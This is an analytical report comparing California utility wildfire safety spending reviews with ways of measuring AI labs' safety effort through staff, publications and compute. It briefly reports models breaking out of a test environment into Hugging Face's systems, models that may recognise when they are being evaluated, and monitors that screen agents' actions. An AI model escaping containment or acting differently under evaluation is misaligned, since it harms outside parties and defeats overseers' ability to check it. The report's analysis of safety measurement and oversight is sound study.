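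SDG&E might still have lost under these rules. The 3.3-foot gap and the untrimmed tree could each have created serious doubt, and the company would then have had to prove that it acted prudently, as in 2017. The result for the Witch fire is more likely to have been different, because SDG&E could have argued that leaving the line on was within the range of reasonable choices.

In a January study, the CPUC (2026) noted that all the large private utilities now hold certificates, so customers pay unless someone can raise serious doubt about a utility's conduct. It also called wildfire's burden on utilities and their customers unsustainable. The presumption protects utilities from bankruptcy, but it also weakens the threat that makes a prudence review useful. How much it weakens that threat depends largely on how carefully the state awards the certificates.

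### From risk-spend efficiency to a cost-benefit ratio

A prudence review comes too late to prevent the fire it examines. Before a utility spends money on safety, the CPUC wants to know how much risk each measure would remove per dollar. Every few years, each utility files an assessment of its main safety risks and the measures it proposes to reduce them. It then requests money for those measures in a general rate case, where the CPUC decides what customers will pay.

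Until recently, utilities ranked measures by risk-spend efficiency:

$$\text{risk-spend efficiency} = \frac{\text{risk score before} - \text{risk score after}}{\text{cost}}$$

The utility expressed deaths and injuries, power cuts, and financial losses as percentages of the worst case for each, then combined them into a score with no units. A measure that removed 300 points for $10 million was a better buy than one that removed 200 points for the same money. But nobody could tell whether either was worth $10 million, because the dollar value of a point was unknown.

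In 2022 the CPUC decided to replace the score with a cost-benefit ratio, which the CPUC (2025) defines as the dollar value of a measure's benefit divided by its estimated cost. Its newer documents call this the benefit-cost ratio. In symbols:

$$\text{cost-benefit ratio} = \frac{\sum_t (p_t C_t - p'_t C'_t)/(1+r)^t}{\text{present value of lifetime cost}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of an accident in year *t* and *C* is its consequences in dollars. The marks show the values after the utility has taken the measure, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. An invented ten-mile stretch of line shows the steps:

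| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a destructive fire | | 1 in 200 a year |
| Consequences | 5 deaths ($76 million), property ($300 million), power cuts ($24 million) | $400 million |
| Yearly risk | $400 million ÷ 200 | $2 million |
| Risk that insulation removes | Two-thirds of the risk for 40 years, discounted at 4% | $26.4 million |
| Lifetime cost | Installation, maintenance and a share of supporting work | $11 million |
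| Cost-benefit ratio | $26.4 million ÷ $11 million | 2.4 |

Some supporting work, such as data systems, removes no risk itself but makes several safety measures possible. Utilities must now divide the cost of this work among those measures, so a programme can't look cheap just because its overheads are recorded elsewhere.

The table uses the $15.2 million value of a life from PG&E's 2024 risk filing. The company's previous filing implied a value of about $100 million, which would raise the consequences in the example to $824 million and the ratio from 2.4 to 4.9. *Decision Closing Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase Proceeding* (Wercinski 2026) reports that the change in value sharply altered the ranking of some of PG&E's risks. CPUC staff observed that it put less emphasis on safety relative to power cuts and financial losses. The new figure is easier to defend because the old one was a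 by-product of the scoring system, but the change did not affect how dangerous PG&E's lines were.

### Burying lines against insulating them

The most expensive choice in PG&E's wildfire programme is whether to bury a power line or leave it overhead and insulate it. *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden* (Borden, 2026) gives PG&E's figures for both. Borden was a paid witness for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), which represents customers. Burying a mile of overhead line costs about $4 million and removes 98% of the risk that it will start a fire. Insulating and strengthening it costs about $0.93 million and removes 67%.

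The better choice depends on how dangerous the mile is. Let *R* be the expected wildfire loss from one mile over the life of the equipment, and assume for simplicity that both measures last equally long and cost the same to maintain:

| *R* ($ million) | Ratio for insulating | Ratio for burying | Ratio for the extra cost of burying | Greatest net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither |
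| 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Insulate |
| 6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Insulate |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 | Bury |

The fourth column applies the marginal rule. Burying costs $3.07 million more than insulating and removes another 31% of the risk, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if *R* exceeds about $9.9 million. At $6 million, burying has a ratio of 1.5 and looks worthwhile by itself, but the extra $3.07 million removes only $1.86 million of expected loss. At $12 million, burying leaves society better off than insulating, even though insulating still has by far the higher ratio.

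The option that removes the most risk per dollar is the better buy when money is short and there are plenty of equally dangerous miles to protect. With $100 million, PG&E could bury 25 miles of power line or insulate about 107, and insulating would remove nearly three times as much risk. PG&E's spending between 2020 and 2026 shows a similar gap. By Borden's calculation from the company's data, it spent $425 million on burying lines for each 1% of wildfire risk removed, and $144 million on overhead work. Burying therefore cost 2.95 times as much, which is a premium of 195%, not the 295% Borden reports.

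### What the ratios in PG&E's 2024 filing left out

PG&E's filing did not make this comparison properly. The Public Advocates Office, the part of the CPUC that argues for customers, said that PG&E had not justified choosing a $6.5 billion burying programme over a $1.7 billion insulation programme. TURN explained that the ratios could mislead because PG&E calculated the ratio for burying on the dangerous lines where it planned to bury, and the ratio for other measures on safer lines. In the table above, that would mean comparing burying on a line where *R* is $12 million with insulating on a line where *R* is $3 million. Burying would have the higher ratio, 2.9 to 2.2, although insulating has the higher ratio whenever the two are compared on the same line.

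PG&E had also given large disasters more weight than their expected loss, basing the weighting on the prices it paid for insurance and catastrophe bonds. Suppose a measure costs $15 million and eliminates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion fire. The expected loss is $10 million, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 0.67. If the weighting multiplies the loss by 2.5, the ratio rises to 1.67 and the measure passes. CPUC staff considered PG&E's approach justified but wanted to see the unweighted results too. TURN doubted that poor households have the same attitude to risk as the large firms that trade in these markets.

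PG&E also put a generous value on avoiding power cuts. It used one average cost for its whole territory, which includes factories and offices, although the rural areas where wildfires are more likely have few of either. It also assumed six deaths for every billion minutes that customers spend without power. At that rate, cutting off 100,000 customers for a day would cause 0.86 deaths, valued at about $13 million. A group of large industrial energy users complained that the staff had accepted this figure without scrutiny. These values strengthen the case for burying lines, because burying a line avoids power cuts that insulating it doesn't.

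The staff did not check PG&E's cost estimates either, and the CPUC evaluation warned that any errors would carry through into the ratios. The staff criticised PG&E for proposing unrealistically poor alternatives, and found its readiness to keep funding old programmes "particularly jarring" where the ratios were very low. PG&E replied that it had justified the programmes whose ratios were below 1.0, as the rules required. Some of these programmes also meet legal obligations. The gross disproportion test in British law can also require a safety measure with a ratio as low as 0.1.

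In April 2025 a CPUC judge ordered PG&E to provide unweighted results, identify the measures that the law requires, and recalculate the cost of power cuts by area. The judge also told PG&E to stop citing "risk tolerance" as a reason for choosing a measure unless the CPUC had set a standard for it. PG&E complied. Wercinski then proposed closing the case, and all five commissioners approved the decision on March 19, 2026 (CPUC 2026). The decision is final, but it did not approve PG&E's spending or choose between burying and insulating, questions that Wercinski left to the rate case.

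The method is still open to dispute. SDG&E (2026) joined the other two utilities in proposing how to calculate ratios for future plans to bury power lines, including what discount rate to use. The discount rate matters for equipment meant to last decades. A benefit of $100,000 a year for 50 years is worth $2.6 million today at a rate of 3%, but only $1.4 million at 7%.

### Who benefits from burying lines

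PG&E prefers to bury lines in the most dangerous areas because, it argues, the reduction in risk is "near permanent" and customers avoid deliberate power cuts. It can also make overhead lines safer by switching them off in dangerous weather and setting them to shut down faster after a fault. PG&E estimates that insulation combined with these two measures is 97% effective, almost the same as burying. But customers then lose power more often, and someone has to make the right decision every time the wind rises, which isn't necessary with buried lines.

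Borden thinks there are cheaper ways to deal with power shutoffs. PG&E wanted $932 million to bury 307 miles of power lines for 2027, on routes where 7,390 customers might face a shutoff. That is about $126,000 per customer, while a home battery costs $10,000 to $20,000. This comparison attributes the whole cost to preventing shutoffs, although burying lines also reduces fire risk, and a home battery doesn't keep traffic lights or cell towers working. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that avoiding shutoffs can't justify most of the expense.

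Synapse Energy Economics' *PG&E’s Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk*, an article by TURN's witness, attributes PG&E's preference for burying power lines to profit. If shareholders earned 5% a year on the capital the utility invests, burying a mile of line would earn them $200,000 in the first year, and insulating it would earn them $46,500. Switching the line off would earn them almost nothing. This gives PG&E a motive to bury too many miles of line, but it doesn't prove that the motive explains any particular choice.

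TURN's evidence on where PG&E buried its lines is more direct. Of the 584 miles that PG&E chose with an early version of its risk model, only 75 were among the roughly 600 miles of line that made up the top 10% of total risk, and 64% of the 584 were in the bottom half of risk.

The second figure makes PG&E's choices look worse than they were. Borden ranked the lines by danger and divided them into groups with equal total risk, so the bottom half contains many more lines than the top half. By his calculation, the most dangerous fifth of PG&E's line segments held 70% of the risk. More than four-fifths of the segments must therefore fall in the bottom half, and a company choosing segments at random would have put most of its work there. The 600 most dangerous miles received 13% of the burying, though they are only about 2.4% of PG&E's 25,000 miles in high-risk areas. PG&E did much better than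 chance on these lines, but still fell far short of what a programme aimed only at risk could have done.

PG&E may have had practical reasons, since burying lines takes years and some routes are easier to dig than others. But the delay also meant that PG&E used the earlier version of the model to choose over two-thirds of the miles it planned to finish between 2023 and 2026. State reviewers found no observable correlation between that version's scores and the next version's. If two versions identify different lines as dangerous, the ratios for individual lines can't be reliable, even if insulation is clearly better value on average.

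Burying some lines is probably justified. PG&E analysed 473 miles line by line and found overhead work more cost-effective than burying on 308 of them. Borden himself supports burying the most dangerous lines. PG&E's *Undergrounding Benchmarking Report* can't show how many miles should be buried, because it compares burying programmes at American utilities and leaves out overhead alternatives.

### Checking what the money bought

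A ratio calculated in advance is a forecast, so the CPUC also requires utilities to report how they spent the money. PG&E has filed risk spending accountability reports, which compare actual with authorised spending. The Public Advocates Office complained that charts based on this data did not show the real progress of each programme. PG&E maintained that the charts met the requirement.

The size of PG&E's shortfall in burying power lines depended on which miles were counted. The CPUC had authorised 1,230 miles for 2023 to 2026. PG&E's recorded and forecast work came to about 1,138 miles, but Borden objected that 98 of those miles replaced lines destroyed by earlier wildfires. Without them, PG&E would finish about 190 miles short, or about $570 million at $3 million a mile. PG&E replied that its plans had always included rebuilding, and later raised its 2026 forecast, which would reduce the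 shortfall to 124 miles. Both sides measured progress in miles, although the aim was to reduce risk and a mile in a safe area counts as much as one in a dangerous area.

Utilities can also spend more than the CPUC has authorised, record the excess in a separate account and seek to recover it from customers later. Long and Ashford, also testifying for TURN, argued that this gave PG&E an incentive to overspend, and that some of the work was a rush to make up for its own earlier neglect. An assessor therefore can't treat high safety spending as a sign of prudence, because a company that neglected its lines for years may have to spend more than one that maintained them. The California State Assembly has analysed a bill that would require an independent audit of five years of wildfire spending before a utility could charge customers for more.

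In August 2025 the CPUC adopted guidelines for a broader document, the risk mitigation accountability report. A utility will first set out the costs and risk reduction it expects, and later report the results against them. An auditor can verify how much the utility spent and how many miles of work it completed, but not how many fires it prevented, so the reported risk reduction will still depend largely on the utility's model.

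### How much risk is acceptable

The same August decision, also final, dealt with a larger gap in what cost-benefit ratios can show. The ratios rank measures well when the utility calculates them for the same lines and on the same assumptions, and they can show which measures cost more than the harm they prevent. But a utility could pay for every measure with a marginal ratio above 1 and still leave more danger than the public will accept, as in the Gordon-Loeb model, or it could find that its customers can't afford them all.

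The missing standard is what the CPUC calls risk tolerance, the maximum residual risk that customers would accept across the whole system, given the cost of reducing it further. The CPUC conceded that utilities currently set this tolerance implicitly through the measures they choose, and that it doesn't reflect what Californians want.

Its staff proposed expressing the tolerance as a curve showing the largest acceptable loss at each probability. In the simplest version, probability multiplied by loss is the same at every point on the curve. If the limit is $10 million a year, the curve permits a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 million, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion. PG&E objected that this would tolerate enormous disasters as long as they were rare. The staff would let the curve be stricter for large disasters, but someone would still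 have to decide how much stricter. TURN thought the curves were opaque and easy for utilities to manipulate.

The staff wanted a forum of interested groups to agree on the tolerance, with the utilities setting levels in the meantime. The staff hoped to move eventually to something like Britain's ALARP standard. Almost every party opposed the forum, doubting that its members could represent Californians or ever agree. TURN didn't want a tolerance standard at all, because it believed tracking residual risk and choosing measures better would achieve the same aim.

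The CPUC left the issue to a later proceeding. It ordered the utilities to survey how other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, set their limits, and to describe how they currently decide what risk to accept. It also required them to report the residual risk from each major hazard and how it has changed over time. Southern California Edison and SDG&E's parent group had warned that reconstructing past risk would take a good deal of guesswork.

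Finally, each utility must now show which measures it would choose with 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its proposed budget. This will show what the last 15% buys, which is useful if customers are paying for measures that achieve little. But the utility's proposal is always the largest of the four budgets, so the comparison can't show that the utility should have asked for more.

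## What AI labs' staff, publications and compute show

California can order an electricity company to report what it spent on each safety programme. For a frontier AI lab, outsiders mostly have to gather their own data or rely on what the lab chooses to publish. They have counted the labs' staff and publications. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released a few figures on compute, the processing power used to train, study and run AI models. Anthropic also filed a share prospectus in October 2026.

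Most of the resulting figures are percentages, and the same safety work can produce very different percentages depending on the total it is divided by.

### One activity at 2, 6 and 20 percent

An invented lab spends $3 billion a year on compute:

| Use of compute | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1,900 |
| Idle | 100 |
| Training new models | 700 |
| Capability experiments | 240 |
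| Safety experiments | 60 |
| Total | 3,000 |

The $60 million for safety experiments is 2% of the lab's total compute spending, 6% of the $1 billion for research and development (R&D, here the last three uses before the total), and 20% of the $300 million for experiments. The lab could advertise 20% while a critic complained about 2%, and both figures would be correct.

The lab also has some freedom over what it counts as safety work. Suppose $120 million of the cost of serving customers pays for classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations for misuse. If the lab counts these as safety work, its safety compute rises to $180 million, or 6% of all compute. The lab now has two 6% figures that measure different things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited disclosures of all of a lab's compute, with separate entries for classifiers and idle chips.

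### Counting safety staff

A March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Mint, included an estimate of how many people worked on safety at four leading labs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The labs had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to make the estimate. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe, of whom 119, nearly a third, were at Anthropic. It estimated that the four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

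Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety work broadly, including keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people who took part in bug bounties, in which companies reward anyone who finds a flaw. Counting outside bug hunters, who aren't employees, makes the share of staff working on safety look larger. But the search probably missed staff who reveal little about their work online, as security engineers have good reasons to do.

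OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and 119 "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time specialists, but a search for specialists won't find them. Still, the labs could have settled the matter by publishing a count and explaining whom it included. And even if Glass.ai missed two-thirds of the safety staff, they would make up only about 10% of the four labs' employees.

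The share for Anthropic alone is harder to work out. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the 119 count dates from six months earlier, and Anthropic was growing fast. If it had 3,500 employees in March, the share was 3.4%.

Headcount is also a poor measure of what staff achieve. According to the column, a core team of roughly a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. The columnist's point was that small projects can bring a company a lot of good publicity, but the example also shows that a small team can do important work.

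### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) counts research output. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke used Gemini-Flash-3, a Google model, to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the probability of safety to a yes or no, and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety publications had changed over time.

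The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to the period around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. However, the evidence for a ranking is weak because the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI had only about six posts a year (59 over ten years), so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Rounding each title's probability of being about safety to 0 or 1 can also distort the results. Ten titles with a 40% probability each would add nothing to the safety count, though about four of them probably are about safety.

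Finke thought the analysis's biggest fault was that it gives every publication equal weight. A blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index can represent very different amounts of work, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts.

One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which the analysis had not covered. This omission could make the share of posts about safety appear to fall when it hadn't. Suppose a lab publishes 10 safety posts and 20 others in one year, then 15 safety posts and 20 others in the next, but puts 10 of the 15 on a separate site. The true share rises from 33% to 43%, while the share on the main site falls to 20%. Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version.

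The other problem is that labs publish much of their safety research but rarely the research that makes their best models more powerful, so even a complete collection of their papers would be misleading. A lab that published all 20 of its safety studies and only 5 of its 200 capability studies would appear to devote 80% of its research to safety, when the real share was 9%. If it then published even fewer capability studies, its apparent safety share would rise without any extra safety work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main AI models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

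### Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent

Compute figures come from inside the labs and so avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company released on September 17, 2026, includes two estimates of its safety compute share, the part of its compute that goes to safety work. Both cover the week of July 13 to 20, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports:

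| Estimate | What Anthropic counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Compute for safety work | All compute for AI R&D |
| About 12% | Compute for safety work within AI-driven R&D | All compute for AI-driven R&D |

In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni describes AI-driven R&D as research that AI carries out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety work includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Neither denominator includes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers.

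Several news reports misstated Anthropic's figures for safety compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the 6% figure correctly but describes the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would measure automation rather than safety. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This expands the denominator to all of the company's compute and narrows the numerator to one kind of safety work.

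Anthropic reported separately that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and that an automatic monitor screened every action before an agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to human reviewers. Counting staff would miss nearly all of this work, because a few people could presumably read 50 transcripts a week, while the computers were checking more than a billion decisions a month.

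Assuming that AI-driven research is part of the R&D total, the two percentages also limit its share of R&D compute. It cannot have taken much more than half, because 12% of a half already accounts for the whole 6% used for safety. If it took a quarter, its safety work would use 3% of the total. The other 3% would come from the remaining three-quarters, where the safety share would be only 4%. Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, doesn't narrow this down. The company calculated it from Slack messages and other work records, so it measures a share of the work, not of the compute.

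### Work that serves both safety and capability

Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. How much this lowers the estimates depends on how much of its research serves both purposes. If 6% of a lab's R&D compute goes purely to safety and another 10% serves both equally, the safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if the lab splits the shared part evenly, and 16% if it counts all of it as safety.

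In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit the compute spent on making models more powerful. They expect labs to redescribe their work to avoid such a limit, so they too would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They do not claim that their definition identifies which work truly improves capabilities, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy.

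A rule like this is sensible for limiting capability research, but it tends to understate a lab's safety work. If one lab followed it and another counted all its shared research as safety, the second could report more than twice the safety share for the same activities. An assessor would need to know both labs' rules before comparing their figures.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today. In the invented lab, the safety team might include 15% of the researchers but use 6% of the R&D compute, simply because training a large model takes far more computing than studying one. Neither percentage alone would be a better measure of the lab's effort than the other.

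Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. This is plausible, since chips leave records of when they were running, while nobody can easily verify how much of an engineer's day went to safety. But the records do not establish what the chips were used for, and someone independent would still have to check that.

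A single week is also a short sample. Suppose the invented lab trains new models during only half the year and spreads its experiments evenly across the whole year. Safety experiments then take 3.5% of R&D compute in a week with a training run and 20% in a week without one, even though the safety team uses the same number of chips in both. The figure for the whole year is 6%. Anthropic's July week may have been typical, but an outsider would need data from many more weeks to tell.

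### What the prospectus adds

The obvious way around these problems would be for a lab to state its safety spending in dollars. A company selling shares to the public has to describe its finances and risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus could have included such a figure.

Wang and Soni, writing for Reuters in September 2026, reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus and found that it did not disclose how much the company was spending on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risks, and 48 described the business. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, about 38 of 277 pages covered risks. A long list of risks protects a company against shareholder lawsuits, so the number of pages does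 not show how much the company spends on reducing those risks.

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's three main categories of cost are serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A reader therefore can't find the safety budget in these categories. All of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of compute, and the company doesn't explain how it divides that pool between its researchers and its customers.

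The prospectus does make it possible to put a rough dollar value on the 6%. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six percent of that is about $356 million. The same $356 million looks smaller against larger totals:

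| Total for the first half of 2026 | Amount | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6.0% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4.0% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

This calculation applies data from one week in July to the six months before it. It also treats all internal use of Claude as R&D, which may make the result too high. It leaves out the salaries of safety staff, which makes it too low as a measure of safety spending. If free access had cost nothing, the result would be $394 million. The estimate still shows that Anthropic was probably spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute for safety, not tens of millions or several billion.

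Some costs of safety would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A delay like this can reduce a company's sales and let rivals catch up, but it requires no additional compute. If the chips stood idle during the delay, the company would use less compute for R&D, and safety's share of that compute would rise. If the company used the chips for other capability research, the share might not change.

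Turning away customers is also expensive. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Based on thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue, that share of nine-month revenue comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, or about three to four times what nine months of safety compute would have cost at the rate estimated above. Not all of these violations were dangerous, since breaking commercial terms may harm only Anthropic. Even so, strict enforcement could cost Anthropic more than all the compute it gives its safety researchers, and a safety compute share would not include that cost.

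### OpenAI's 20 percent overhead

OpenAI's figures measure another quantity, the compute that safety monitoring adds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

It would be easy to mistake this for a statement that OpenAI spends 20% of its compute on safety. If *o* is the overhead and *c* is the part of the lab's original compute that the monitoring covers, monitoring takes up this share of the new total:

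$$\text{monitoring share} = \frac{oc}{1 + oc}$$

If monitoring adds 20% to the compute of whatever it covers, it uses about 2% of the lab's total compute when it covers a tenth of the lab's other compute, 9% when it covers half and 17% when it covers all of it. The share stays below 20% even at full coverage because the total includes the monitoring.

The overhead could also change without any change in safety. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10%. A reader comparing the two percentages might conclude that OpenAI had become less careful, when it had only become more efficient. As with the electricity networks, someone has to check what the spending achieved.

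OpenAI introduced the monitoring after models it was testing broke out of their test environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses may have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did, but the 20% doesn't include them.

In September 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI was shifting 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. This figure describes the increase in safety compute, not the total. If the percentages refer to all compute, a lab that previously used 3% for safety would then use 8 to 13%. To compare OpenAI's shift with Anthropic's 6%, an assessor would need to know OpenAI's starting point, how much of its compute goes to R&D, and whether the shift includes compute used for monitoring.

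### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year, according to Mint's column, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute.

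The promise was also smaller than it sounded. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI offered 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point, to be spread over four years. Compute at leading labs was growing quickly, so a fixed amount would become a smaller and smaller share of the total. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to safety over four years, or 5 a year. If it uses 50 units in the first year and doubles its use every year after that, the result is:

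| Year | Compute used | Promised to safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Total | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |

The lab would have kept its promise in full while devoting less than 3% of its compute to safety. OpenAI's announcement did specify what the 20% was a share of, but many people remember only the 20%. A proposed minimum share for AI labs has to specify both the total and the period, or a lab could meet it while devoting little of its compute to safety.

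Outsiders could not have checked even the smaller promise while the team existed, because OpenAI published neither the amount of compute it had secured by mid-2023 nor the amount the team had used since. The evidence that OpenAI fell short came from people who had worked there or knew the team. Such people can be well informed, but they may also have left on bad terms.

### Following one lab over time

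Regular figures would be more useful than a single estimate or promise. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and wants other labs to do the same, though it acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. Many of the problems above become less serious if a lab keeps its definitions the same. A definition that understates safety work will probably understate it by a similar proportion each year, so a large change in the figure is still likely to reflect a real change in the work.

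The lab would need to publish the amounts as well as the share. Over three years, the invented lab might report:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute ($ million) | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| All R&D compute ($ million) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Safety compute share | 6% | 4% | 12% |

In the second year the lab doubles its safety compute, but safety's share of compute falls because the rest of its research grows faster. In the third it halves its safety compute, but the share triples because it cuts everything else even more. Someone who saw only the percentages would wrongly conclude that safety compute fell in the second year and rose in the third. The percentages do show whether safety research is keeping pace with capability research, which matters if more powerful models need more safety work.

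Such a series could give an assessor good reason to question a lab. If weekly figures showed Anthropic's share falling from 6% to 3% over a year, with no change in definition, the company would have to explain why. It might have found more efficient methods, or it might have given safety a lower priority. This is worth asking early, because the Texas City refinery explosion followed years of budget cuts.

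A rising or falling share still doesn't establish whether the spending is adequate. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together, which implies that the present 6% partly reflects the race between them. Because the figure shows what one lab does under competitive pressure, it can't serve as the standard for what the lab should do. An average of peers under pressure would have the same problem.

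No one knows how much risk a given amount of safety compute removes. Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. One reader of Finke's analysis argued that nothing the labs call safety work could prevent a catastrophe, in which case even a share of 50% would be inadequate. Few safety researchers would go that far, but a compute figure cannot refute the claim because it doesn't measure the research's results.

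Anthropic warned in the same draft that its models may realise when they are being evaluated, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A lab might respond by running twice as many tests, which would raise its safety compute share. But if its models had meanwhile become better at recognising tests, the lab could still know less than before about how they behave in ordinary use.

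## Spending shares proposed for AI labs and the models behind them

Several researchers have proposed a share that a lab, or a whole country, should spend on AI safety. These shares are constructed benchmarks, like the cost of Sweden's imaginary power networks, because nobody knows of a lab with sufficient safety work from which to derive the number. The quality of each benchmark therefore depends on the reasoning and assumptions behind it.

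### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, makes the best-known proposal, that major technology companies and public funders should give at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper dates from 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024.

They say that the stakes justify the number, and that it would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. The only work they cite for it is a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. They did not estimate what solving those problems would cost, or how much risk a third of the budget would remove compared with a fifth or a half. The proposal is a judgment about priorities by people who know the field well, rather than a calculation.

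Even the comparison with capability research is imprecise. If a lab spends a third of its research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The two get equal amounts only if capabilities also get a third and the last third goes to something else.

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues covers research on overseeing AI systems, understanding their inner workings and testing them for dangerous abilities, but also work on reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A lab could therefore reach a third partly through work it doesn't currently label as safety.

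### From 5 to 25 percent of compute

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed limits on how labs use their compute. A lab would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group thinks such limits would be most useful from about the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

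The lab would have to publish the results and code of its safety work, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety organisations. This requirement is meant to stop it from relabelling capability research as safety work. A lab that used the published share to improve its models would pay the whole cost of the research and give the results to its rivals.

The AI Futures Project proposes starting the minimum safety share at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to about 25%. The group offers 25% only as an example. It describes its proposals as tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them.

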